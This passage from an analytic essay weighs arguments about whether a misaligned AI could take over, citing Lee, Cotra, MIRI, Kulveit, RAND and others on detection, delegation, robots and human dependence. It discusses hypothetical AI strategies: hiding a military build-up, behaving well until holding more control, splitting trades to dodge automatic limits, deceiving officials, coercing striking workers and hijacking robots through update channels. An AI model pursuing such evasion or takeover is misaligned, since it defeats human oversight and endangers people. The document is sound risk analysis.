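He acknowledges that his scenario depends on several guesses. He also admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden breakthrough that people could have made years earlier, though he offers wheels on suitcases as an exception. Large language models need data centres, and millions of people already use them. If superintelligence came from these models instead, people would have much more opportunity to see what the earlier versions could do.

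The time needed to build and test things might also slow a superintelligence down. Lee gives the example of a new rocket, which a million fast AIs could design much sooner than human engineers could, but which someone would still have to build and test. A reader replied that engineers build skyscrapers of entirely new design without first having a few prototypes collapse. Both are right about their own example, but a new kind of weapon seems more like the rocket.

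*Contra EY* collects cases of how long new technologies have taken. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after scientists first synthesised mRNA, and the atomic bomb came 40 years after Einstein's theory of relativity. These figures probably overstate the delay for a determined AI, because few people were trying for much of that time. Nobody knew about nuclear fission until 1938, and once governments wanted a bomb, they had one within seven years. But building it still required factories the size of towns, so the case also supports Lee.

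### What the argument can establish

The argument from superintelligence shows that our failure to think of a plan is poor evidence that none exists. Lee could rule out the island and the secret workshops and still have ruled out very little. But the argument cannot show that any plan would work from a given starting point. Someone who cannot say what the AI would do also cannot say how much money, time or equipment it would need, and limited integration restricts all three.

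We can predict that Stockfish will win because it has played an enormous number of games against people and other programs. We have no such record for a superintelligence. A failed attempt by a weaker AI would settle little, since believers could say that it was not capable enough, and a successful attempt would come too late to be useful. According to Lawfare's review of the book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

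Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and compare the book's method to theology. They have a stake in the debate because they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say it will help destroy the world. Much of their essay is about whether AI will be misaligned at all, but they also attack the book's sharp division between a time when AI is too weak to kill us and a later time when it would succeed if it tried. They say there is a wide range in between, and that Microsoft falls within it because nobody can simply switch it off, but it could not take over the world either. They argue that if AIs pass through the same range, people will see what goes wrong and correct it.

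That objection is good if AIs spend years in the middle of the range and misbehave during that time. It is much weaker if an AI waits until it is strong to misbehave, or if it crosses the range in a few weeks, as Byrnes thinks possible.

Parts of the question could be made more testable. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* proposes choosing one technology, fixing some assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long the AI would need to develop it or what resources that would take. For Lee's factory, one could ask how long 10,000 AIs, each as good as a remote worker, would need to set up secret production of 1,000 armed drones a month, and how many suppliers would have to know. The answer would not cover routes that nobody has thought of, though these may be rarer in some fields than in others. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues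 that the physics of energy is so well understood that humans have probably at least considered any power source a superintelligence might build. Surprises seem more likely in biology, software and persuasion, where we know less about what is possible.

### How much capability, time and secrecy

Lee's argument requires that a military build-up would probably be detected at some point, even if detection is unlikely at any single step. Suppose that a build-up takes 60 steps that an outsider might notice, such as a permit application or a large order of explosives, and that each has a 5% chance of starting an investigation that ends the project. The AI's chance of completing all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so even fairly inattentive authorities would usually stop it.

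If another route took only five steps, each with the same 5% risk of discovery, the AI would have a 77% chance of success. If it still needed 60 steps but hid them well enough to cut the risk to 0.5% each, its chance would be 74%. So Lee also has to assume that there is no short route, and that the AI is not much better at hiding than the authorities are at finding it. He must also assume that one discovery would make other attempts harder. An AI that could run 20 separate build-ups, with nobody connecting them, would have about a 60% chance of completing at least one, even at 5% risk per step. An ordinary hacker who fails can try again, but the discovery of one secret robot factory would probably start a search for others.

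Karnofsky's argument works with AIs of roughly human ability, but it requires a great many of them and a long time, probably years if they have to build factories. Throughout that time, people must fail to notice, fail to agree on what they are seeing, or be too frightened to act. His argument therefore depends on poor detection at least as much as Lee's depends on good detection.

Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes assume a far more capable AI, so they can allow for it having much less time and facing much better detection. Their arguments depend mostly on how large a handicap that capability can overcome. Byrnes's argument also requires the leap to superintelligence to be quick and to take little compute. If it took ten years and a hundred data centres, governments would at least know where to look.

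## Whether delegation would stay limited

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that the amount of control people give AI is fixed. Another objection is that an AI with little control is weak, but AI won't have little control for long. On this view, people will willingly hand over the power grid and the banks because doing so is profitable, so a misaligned AI won't need a secret base or stolen passwords to gain control of them.

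### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required* makes this case. It is a signed essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, and is part of a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

Safety researchers once argued over how tightly developers would restrict a powerful AI. Some imagined a computer with no network connection and a single text channel to a few trusted staff. Developers instead trained their models on the whole internet and let them write and run code, often with only token oversight. The essay says they did this because it worked. In 2016, Google used an AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%, and every competitor soon has to match a saving like that.

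Organisations also tend to use the best AI they can afford and to switch when a better one appears. Switching used to mean months of rebuilding software and converting old data, but AI now does much of that work. An AI that could threaten humanity would have to be one of the most capable. The author therefore expects it to be the AI that already runs much of the economy.

This argument is persuasive if the developer sells the AI as soon as it is ready and customers adopt it at once. A grid operator that takes three years to approve new software would be using a model several generations old, which would control the grid but be less able than the newest models to exploit that control. A developer might also keep its strongest model for its own research, and that model would then control very little outside the laboratory.

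### Two trading firms

The essay's main example is two investment firms with equally good AIs for day trading. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. The essay gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose two trading firms each use an AI that recommends 1,000 trades a day, and each trade earns $200 on average. One firm only makes trades its analysts have checked. They can check 100 a day and cost $5,000 a day, so the firm makes 100 × $200 − $5,000 = $15,000 a day. The other firm makes all 1,000 trades without checking them and earns $200,000. Investors will notice, and the first firm will have to dismiss its analysts or close.

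This leaves out the losses that checking prevents. Suppose that on one day in 1,000, at random, the AI makes a disastrous series of trades that the analysts would have stopped. Skipping the checks earns an extra $185,000 a day, so it pays on average unless a disaster costs more than $185 million (1,000 × $185,000). If a disaster costs $500 million, checking is the better policy. But the careless firm's owners may have put in only $50 million. Skipping the checks still pays for them, because they can lose that much and start another firm while lenders and trading partners bear the other $450 million.

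They also have a 78% chance of getting through the first year (250 trading days) without a disaster, and their results look excellent until one happens.

Those figures are based on the assumption that disasters happen at random. A misaligned AI that was waiting for more control would avoid an early disaster, so competition would keep rewarding the careless firm until the AI had that control.

Firms can check some actions without checking all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a firm whose staff approved every action would probably lose to a less safe competitor, which is one reason they prefer automatic limits. If a simple program blocked the largest 5% of trades and cost $1,000 a day, the firm would still make about $189,000 and could easily survive. The program would prevent some accidents, but it would be less effective against an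 AI that knew the limit and split one large trade into 20 small ones.

### Why removal gets harder

The essay suggests that people could still try to take control back from AI, but would find it harder once they were used to its benefits. It gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Before the AI arrives, saving 100 is normal. Afterwards, removing it would mean letting 100 more patients die each week.

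The actual harm from removing the AI can grow too. If the hospital has stopped training doctors in the old methods, it might save only 60 patients a week without the AI.

The author gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes in his honour. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Turning off a dangerous AI would take longer, and people would first have to agree that it was dangerous. The New York blackout of 2003 lasted 29 hours and led to as many as 90 deaths. An official who wanted to deliberately cause a similar blackout would face opposition from experts who sincerely thought the AI was safe. The author therefore calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning something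 physically possible that nobody should expect to happen.

But the hospital could switch to another AI rather than go back to having none, whereas Americans in 1931 had no second electricity supply to switch to. The essay points out that switching has become easy, and this applies to abandoning an AI as much as to upgrading. If investigators showed that its model was misaligned, the hospital could perhaps install last year's version and save 190 patients a week instead of 200.

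Replacing a misaligned AI with another model fails if the new model has the same flaw, which is quite likely if developers train their models in similar ways. It also fails if nobody can tell which models are safe. Still, the essay tends to equate depending on AI in general with being unable to remove any individual AI, and the first does not always imply the second.

### Losing control without a seizure

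In *Takeover Not Required*, an AI eventually uses its control against people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more, which is that none of these systems can run without people.

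People can buy goods because employers need their work and pay them wages. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, most income no longer goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. They may increasingly sell to AI-run businesses. People might live comfortably for a long time on dividends or government payments while losing their influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

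Each step toward wider delegation can make sense to whoever takes it. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to faster ones. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they hire people, but face few equivalents when they use AI. Young people avoid training for jobs that they expect AI to take, so fewer people could take those jobs back later.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator has to worry about a coup. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated security forces would have much less to fear from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that are funded by oil revenue and so depend less on taxpayers.

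The argument about culture is the most speculative. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it through what they write, recommend and discuss. The nearest existing example is Sydney, a moody, hostile but fairly harmless personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

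Kulveit and colleagues argue that government intervention can just move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, citizens can buy things again, but they then depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

The paper describes mechanisms and historical parallels but does not estimate how fast any of this would happen. Norway is a well-known exception to the comparison with oil. It was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive a government's reduced need for its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, and no country has yet tried doing without all three.

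If the argument is right, integration itself is the danger. Lee saw a lack of integration as a barrier that would keep a hostile AI from getting the means to do harm. In this account, people lose control by delegating to AIs, even if no AI is hostile and each one does what its owner asks. This loss of control would still be a takeover in the sense used here, because people could not reverse it.

Integration would also weaken the protection against hostile AIs. Thompson's superintelligence spares people because it needs what they produce, and each job that AI takes over reduces that need.

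### How fast people hand over control

How soon any of this could matter depends on how quickly AI is adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades. They point out that for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but mostly so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration slow adoption further in medicine and other high-stakes fields.

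Their best-known example is Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of cases. According to the AI Incident Database, researchers checked its alerts against the records of 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Of its 6,971 alerts, 88% were false alarms. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* adds that the tool identified only 7% of the sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients a warning would have helped most. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool did no better than chance when it had only data from before any tests or treatment. Epic objected that the researchers in the first study had not calibrated the tool for their patients and had defined sepsis differently.

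Narayanan and Kapoor use this case to show why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it seems to be at least as good an example of hospitals adopting one quickly. The Michigan hospital was already using the tool when the researchers tested it, and Pew reports that nobody had published an independent test before then. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts Epic's share of US hospitals and health systems at 56%, though some of them may not have used this tool. The better evidence of caution is that the tool could only raise an alert, and a doctor still decided what to do.

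The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and quickly reach superintelligence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants advice can open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week.

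They also doubt that an embarrassing failure would slow delegation to AI. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its developer briefly took it offline, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such statistics count users without showing what they use AI for. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

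The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that the surveys must have asked about different things. Even the 76% figure is about advice, and a doctor who takes advice is still responsible for the prescription. But a doctor who accepts the chatbot's answer 99 times out of 100 has in practice delegated a great deal, and neither survey would show this.

The two sides are also partly discussing different sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes largely from hospitals, courts and factories. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where it needs robots and refitted factories, but is most concerned about AI use by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. In 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and an AI that works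 on its own successor could do harm even if no hospital or power station had adopted it.

By late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This supports the AI Futures Project's view of those companies, but it is much weaker evidence about power grids or operating theatres, because the number of users does not measure what an AI is allowed to do there without a person's approval.

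Both sides of this dispute agree that AI will spread gradually until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They said so in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together for Asterisk in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed if people build and deploy such a system within ten years. Three members of the other side gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of strong AGI.

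### What could keep delegation limited

Poor reliability is the only limit on delegation that works without anyone deciding to impose it. Both sides thought that in 2029 AI might still be too unreliable for settings where failure is unacceptable, and might not even book flights dependably. They also expected that AI would not be discovering new science on its own by early 2029. That forecast was too cautious, since AI systems were already proving famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. The forecast about reliability may hold up better, because a computer can check a proof but has no comparable way to check a decision about a patient or a power grid. But AI becomes more reliable as it becomes more capable, so unreliability will limit delegation least when a misaligned AI would be most dangerous.

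Liability works when victims can tell who harmed them and the company can afford to pay. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars to show that careful companies can outcompete less careful ones. Waymo expanded cautiously and leads the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. The crashes were visible, and people knew whose cars were involved. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm and competition has rewarded the less careful companies. A misaligned AI that behaved well while it gained control would be closer to the social media case, because there would be no visible harm to investigate.

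Waymo is also an odd example of limited delegation, because its caution made it better at handing control to software, and its cars now drive with nobody at the wheel. If careful firms outcompete less careful ones, AI will still take over tasks, though it may be safer when it does.

Regulation can protect careful firms from careless competitors, as safety rules eventually did in mining and aviation. To keep delegation limited, it would also have to cover doctors using chatbots and military contracts for AI, which don't much resemble a regulated purchase such as a hospital buying a medical device. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it prevents, and countries that forgo AI may fall behind those that use it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a country with lax rules mostly harms itself.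 They note that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, where accidents turned local people against the technology. The comparison is fair for accidents, but an AI trying to gain power would have no reason to confine itself to the country with lax rules.

People could deliberately limit delegation before any accident happens. In the joint statement, both sides say that current AIs should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. The AI 2027 team adds that people might hand over some of these later, after rigorous proof that an AI is safe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the team and others have since proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, which would give slower institutions more time to prepare.

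Limiting delegation requires rivals to hold back too, and they can agree to this much more easily early on, before they depend on AI. A grid operator that has never let AI run its network gives up some savings by continuing to refuse. If it handed over control ten years ago and no longer has engineers who can run the network by hand, taking back control could cause blackouts.

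## How much of the physical economy a takeover would need

An AI that ran a power grid would still need people to repair the cables. Lee made this point in 2023 but did not work out how many people an AI would need, or for how long. Researchers at RAND, a US organisation that studies national security, have since examined what an AI would need to kill everyone. Cotra has tried to forecast when AI could manage without people, and has suggested counting how many people AI still needs.

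### What extinction would take

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND tried to disprove their own hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer recounts in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team was sceptical of AI doom and of forecasts that put a percentage on it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), but not whether it would try to.

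Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, and a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

That finding concerns extinction and gives little reassurance about nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways the RAND team thought AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions (granted access), an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions (human intermediaries), or it might take control of the weapons systems itself if safeguards were weak (acquired access).

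The team could not rule out that a pathogen would cause human extinction, but could not determine whether this was likely. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The AI would have to reach those survivors after the pandemic had killed most of the people who kept its electricity on. To do that, it would need human helpers or robots that could do many kinds of physical work.

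Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team concluded that somebody could in principle make the earth uninhabitable by manufacturing enough of certain very potent greenhouse gases, but they were unsure what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise industrial-scale chemical production and hide the purpose of that production from international monitors.

From these cases the team drew up four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

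1. the objective of doing so;
2. control over key physical systems;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
4. the ability to survive without human maintainers.

Vermeer says an AI that lacked any one of these requirements would fail. Slow integration affects the second and the fourth, but it constrains the fourth more, because an AI might steal control of a chemical plant but could not steal a robot workforce that nobody had built.

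The fourth requirement is a problem even for an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. Such an AI could accept losing power after everyone was dead, but in the pathogen case it would lose power while people were still alive. Geoengineering may be an exception, because the gases would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running.

The study covers only three methods, and a more capable AI might find another. The team also accepted that a real attacker might combine methods, which would make the shortcomings of each matter less. The result is good evidence that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, but weaker evidence that no AI could kill everyone.

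The study does not cover takeover short of extinction. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society "was not enough for us". An AI that wanted control would not need to reach the last isolated village, and it could keep its human maintainers alive and working. Occupying armies have often run power stations and railways with the local staff. Such an AI would still need two of the four requirements, control over physical systems and some ability to persuade or deceive people. It would need to be able to survive without maintainers only if they could refuse to work for it.

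### AI that needs nobody

In January 2026 Cotra turned that last requirement into something people could forecast. Her test of self-sufficiency is whether the AIs could use the chips, power stations, factories and robots they already had to keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. To grow, they might first make their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would need more chips, which means mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers, and constructing buildings and power sources to house and power the chips.

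An AI could have the skills for all this and still not be self-sufficient, if people had kept the job of building and repairing power stations. The milestone depends on integration as well as capability. Cotra considers this an advantage, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption there by more than a couple of years. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

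When Cotra and Lee debated this in Asterisk in 2026, Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee based this mostly on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he could think of no major breakthrough they needed. Waymo will likewise take years to replace most taxis, because it needs factories and permits. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities and the 100 million or more affordable ones that AI would need.

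### Hands, repair and tacit knowledge

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra suspects that the main reason is the AI controlling them, in which case better AI could make existing designs useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

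Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that a robot hand might make up for its shortcomings with sensors that people don't have, as self-driving cars make up for lacking human eyes with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. So bad hands may be more of a delay than a barrier, though people would have to refit a lot of machines.

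Repair seems the harder problem. Lee contrasted a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. The number of robots at work depends as much on how long they last as on how many the factories make. If factories produce 10 million a year and each works for ten years, there will eventually be 100 million at work. If each lasts only a week, there will never be more than about 190,000.

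Self-sufficient AIs would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong.

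Cotra replied that chip companies could train AI on those jobs before anyone disappeared, and would want to, because AI companies are already ordering more chips than TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker, can easily supply. She added that future AIs might learn quickly enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable but was less sure that replacing their workers would be, since he expected that routine tasks were already automated and the remaining staff were there to deal with faults.

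Cotra's first answer is persuasive for a chip factory, where losing a day's output is very expensive. Collier raised the harder case of obscure suppliers further up the chain. The answer is less persuasive there, because few companies would pay to train an AI to run one small chemical works. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do such jobs, so her forecast depends on both the profit motive and AI that can learn unfamiliar physical work.

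She also thinks AIs could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Superintelligent AIs might direct people and laboratory robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agreed that enough smart AIs would probably find a way, but he thought it might take decades. They disagree about how fast an AI much more intelligent than people could invent radically new technology, which can't be resolved with figures about robots.

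### How quickly robots are arriving

The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was over 38,000, and that shops, theme parks and public spaces accounted for most of the recent growth.

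Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another firm's estimate of 19,100 for the first half of the year, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Fortune (2026) cites just over 13,000 for all of 2025.

Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. In Counterpoint's figures, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and producing training data for other robots, while 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses. TechNode (2026) reports, from a different count, that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. The two firms must be classifying the robots differently, perhaps because a robot rented out to perform at a shop opening can count as either entertainment or commercial use.

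The world probably has about 60,000 humanoid robots. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI. If the number is 20 million, the robots would replace only 0.3% of them even if each robot could fully replace one person, which it can't.

But that share could grow quickly. Counterpoint expects makers to ship over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. If output kept tripling every year, it would pass 100 million a year in 2033. If it doubled every year, it would pass that level in 2037, and if it doubled every three years, in 2059. Cotra asked Lee whether to extrapolate such a trend once it had clearly begun. Lee agreed that manufacturing is fairly predictable after that point, but he did not accept that today's humanoids were good enough to count as the beginning.

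Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, are also wary of the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing. They instead estimated how many robots factories and suppliers could produce. With unlimited funding, a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are the precision gears between a motor and a joint, which existing suppliers make in quantities sufficient for roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. A robot with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gears as a simple one, so the better hands that Lee wants would also make robots harder to mass-produce.

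If humanoid robots become able to do most manual work and demand for them jumps at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Even if output then stayed at 5 to 10 million a year, factories would make another 25 to 50 million robots by the end of 2035, within Cotra's ten years. This leaves out robots helping to build robots, which would speed up production.

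Manufacturing scale alone therefore does not rule out Cotra's forecast. But the calculation starts from robots that can do most manual work, and Lee doubts they will exist soon. His much longer forecast must depend mainly on arguments about hands, repair and tacit knowledge.

### The number of people an AI needs

Full self-sufficiency would be hard to reach, and a misaligned AI might not need it. Cotra points out that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks. In the debate, she proposed tracking how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs. She guessed that the number today is in the tens of millions. Lee did not dispute this, but nobody has done the research needed for a proper estimate. Cotra would like someone to study the whole chain of production, from mines to data centres, and record which tasks are done by people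 and which by machines.

She suggested a future in which millions of robots did most of the work and a thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee thought an AI could run a society roughly that way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it, which he hoped they wouldn't. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered around the world. If the AI needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

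The number determines how many people an AI would have to win over. If it could bribe, persuade or frighten one person in every 100,000, it would have 80,000 helpers in a world of 8 billion. That is 0.4% of what it would need if the number were 20 million, but 80 times what it would need if the number were 1,000. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important to the question of takeover.

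The volunteers would need the right skills, or at least be people the AI could teach. Eighty thousand volunteers are unlikely to include the technicians who understand a particular chip factory. But an AI that had learned the technicians' jobs could tell an unskilled helper which valve to turn. So AI that acquires tacit knowledge makes people easier to replace with other people, even if robots don't improve.

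Automation reduces the number of people needed to sustain AIs, but growth in the AI economy can offset that reduction. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand production. If 20 million people sustain today's AIs and machines take over 99% of the work, 200,000 people could sustain the same number of AIs. If the AI population then grew a hundredfold, it would need 20 million people again. Employment statistics might show no change, even though an AI that settled for today's AI population would need only 200,000 people.

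An AI attempting a takeover might need much less than that. It could run fewer copies of itself, and for a year or two it could rely on existing chips and spare parts instead of new ones from Taiwan. During that time it would need perhaps thousands of people, rather than millions, to run the power, cooling and networks at a few sites. A fortified government laboratory with its own power station would already have such a staff. Tens of millions of people is therefore a fair guess at what AI needs to last indefinitely, but probably a large overestimate of what one AI would need to get through its first year in power.

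An AI could also depend on many people without being under their control. A strike by 20 million workers would certainly stop an AI that depended on them, but it could also hurt the strikers. The same grid supplies the data centres and the workers' homes, so unless the engineers could cut off the data centres separately, they would cut off their own families' power too. The AI could reward those who kept working and punish the leaders of the strike, as dictators do.

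In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how far output would fall if people stopped working. Today it would fall by 100% in every major sector. Farm machines, for example, would sit idle. She calls the point at which machines can barely keep going by themselves "adequacy". At "parity", losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if people left, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer's play.

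Suppose an industry makes 100 chips a day with human workers, and adequate machines would let it make two a day without them. An AI would still have good reason to bargain with the workers, because it would lose nearly all its output if it drove them away. But they could no longer shut the AI down by refusing to work, and it might well outlast a strike, since they need to eat. The workers would lose their strongest threat once the machines were adequate, even though most people would still have jobs and, judging by output figures, would still be worth employing.

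Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. She thinks AI production (the whole chain of chips, factories and power stations) would follow, at a pace that depends mostly on how fast companies could install AI and build robots for it to operate. She thinks that by the time production reached supremacy, AIs could trivially take over if they wanted to.

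### Robots that other people have bought

Robots could be useful to a misaligned AI long before they could replace millions of workers. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve an adversary, which could be a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI. The AI could take control of robots that their owners had already put in homes, warehouses and streets, without building or buying any itself. It could exploit a flaw that many of them shared, or send them instructions through the channel their maker uses for updates.

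What a misaligned AI could do with hacked robots depends on their bodies. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), 16 million drones and 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. They worry most about robots that can move around freely, handle objects with skill and run an advanced AI on their own computers. Cutting the network connection would presumably not stop such a robot.

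Cotra and Lee disagree about whether software or hardware is the main thing holding humanoids back, and the answer affects how serious this danger is. If it is software, an update could turn a robot bought for a dance show into a competent worker overnight, and hijackers would benefit as much as owners. New software would not help much if the problem is the hands and joints.

The number of companies making humanoids also matters. AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, made about three quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese makers together accounted for more than 97%, according to TechNode. Vermeer and colleagues fear that dependence on Chinese suppliers would make spying and sabotage easier for China. The makers' nationality would hardly matter to a misaligned AI, but it could reach a large share of the world's humanoids by breaking into those two companies. AgiBot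 alone had produced 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

In the worst case Vermeer and colleagues imagine, hijacked robots and vehicles attack infrastructure across the United States and block the roads that emergency services need. They add that repairs could be slow if robots had replaced the people who used to do them. The damage would be serious, but using the robots to hold on to power would be much harder, because the robots would need charging and repair while people tried to disable them.

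Officials might also lose time working out who was responsible. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the US president's security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

To reduce the danger, Vermeer and colleagues suggest giving each robot only the strength, speed, sensors and computing power its job requires, and favouring specialised robots over general ones. They also suggest keeping the most advanced AI out of the software that controls a robot's movements, and allowing updates only by cable at an authorised charging station. The cable rule would stop someone from hijacking a robot with a wireless update, but it would not stop a corrupted update from the manufacturer. Their proposed encrypted wireless channel, through which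 authorised people could steer a robot away from danger, would be useful in an emergency but would also be an obvious target for an AI trying to take control.

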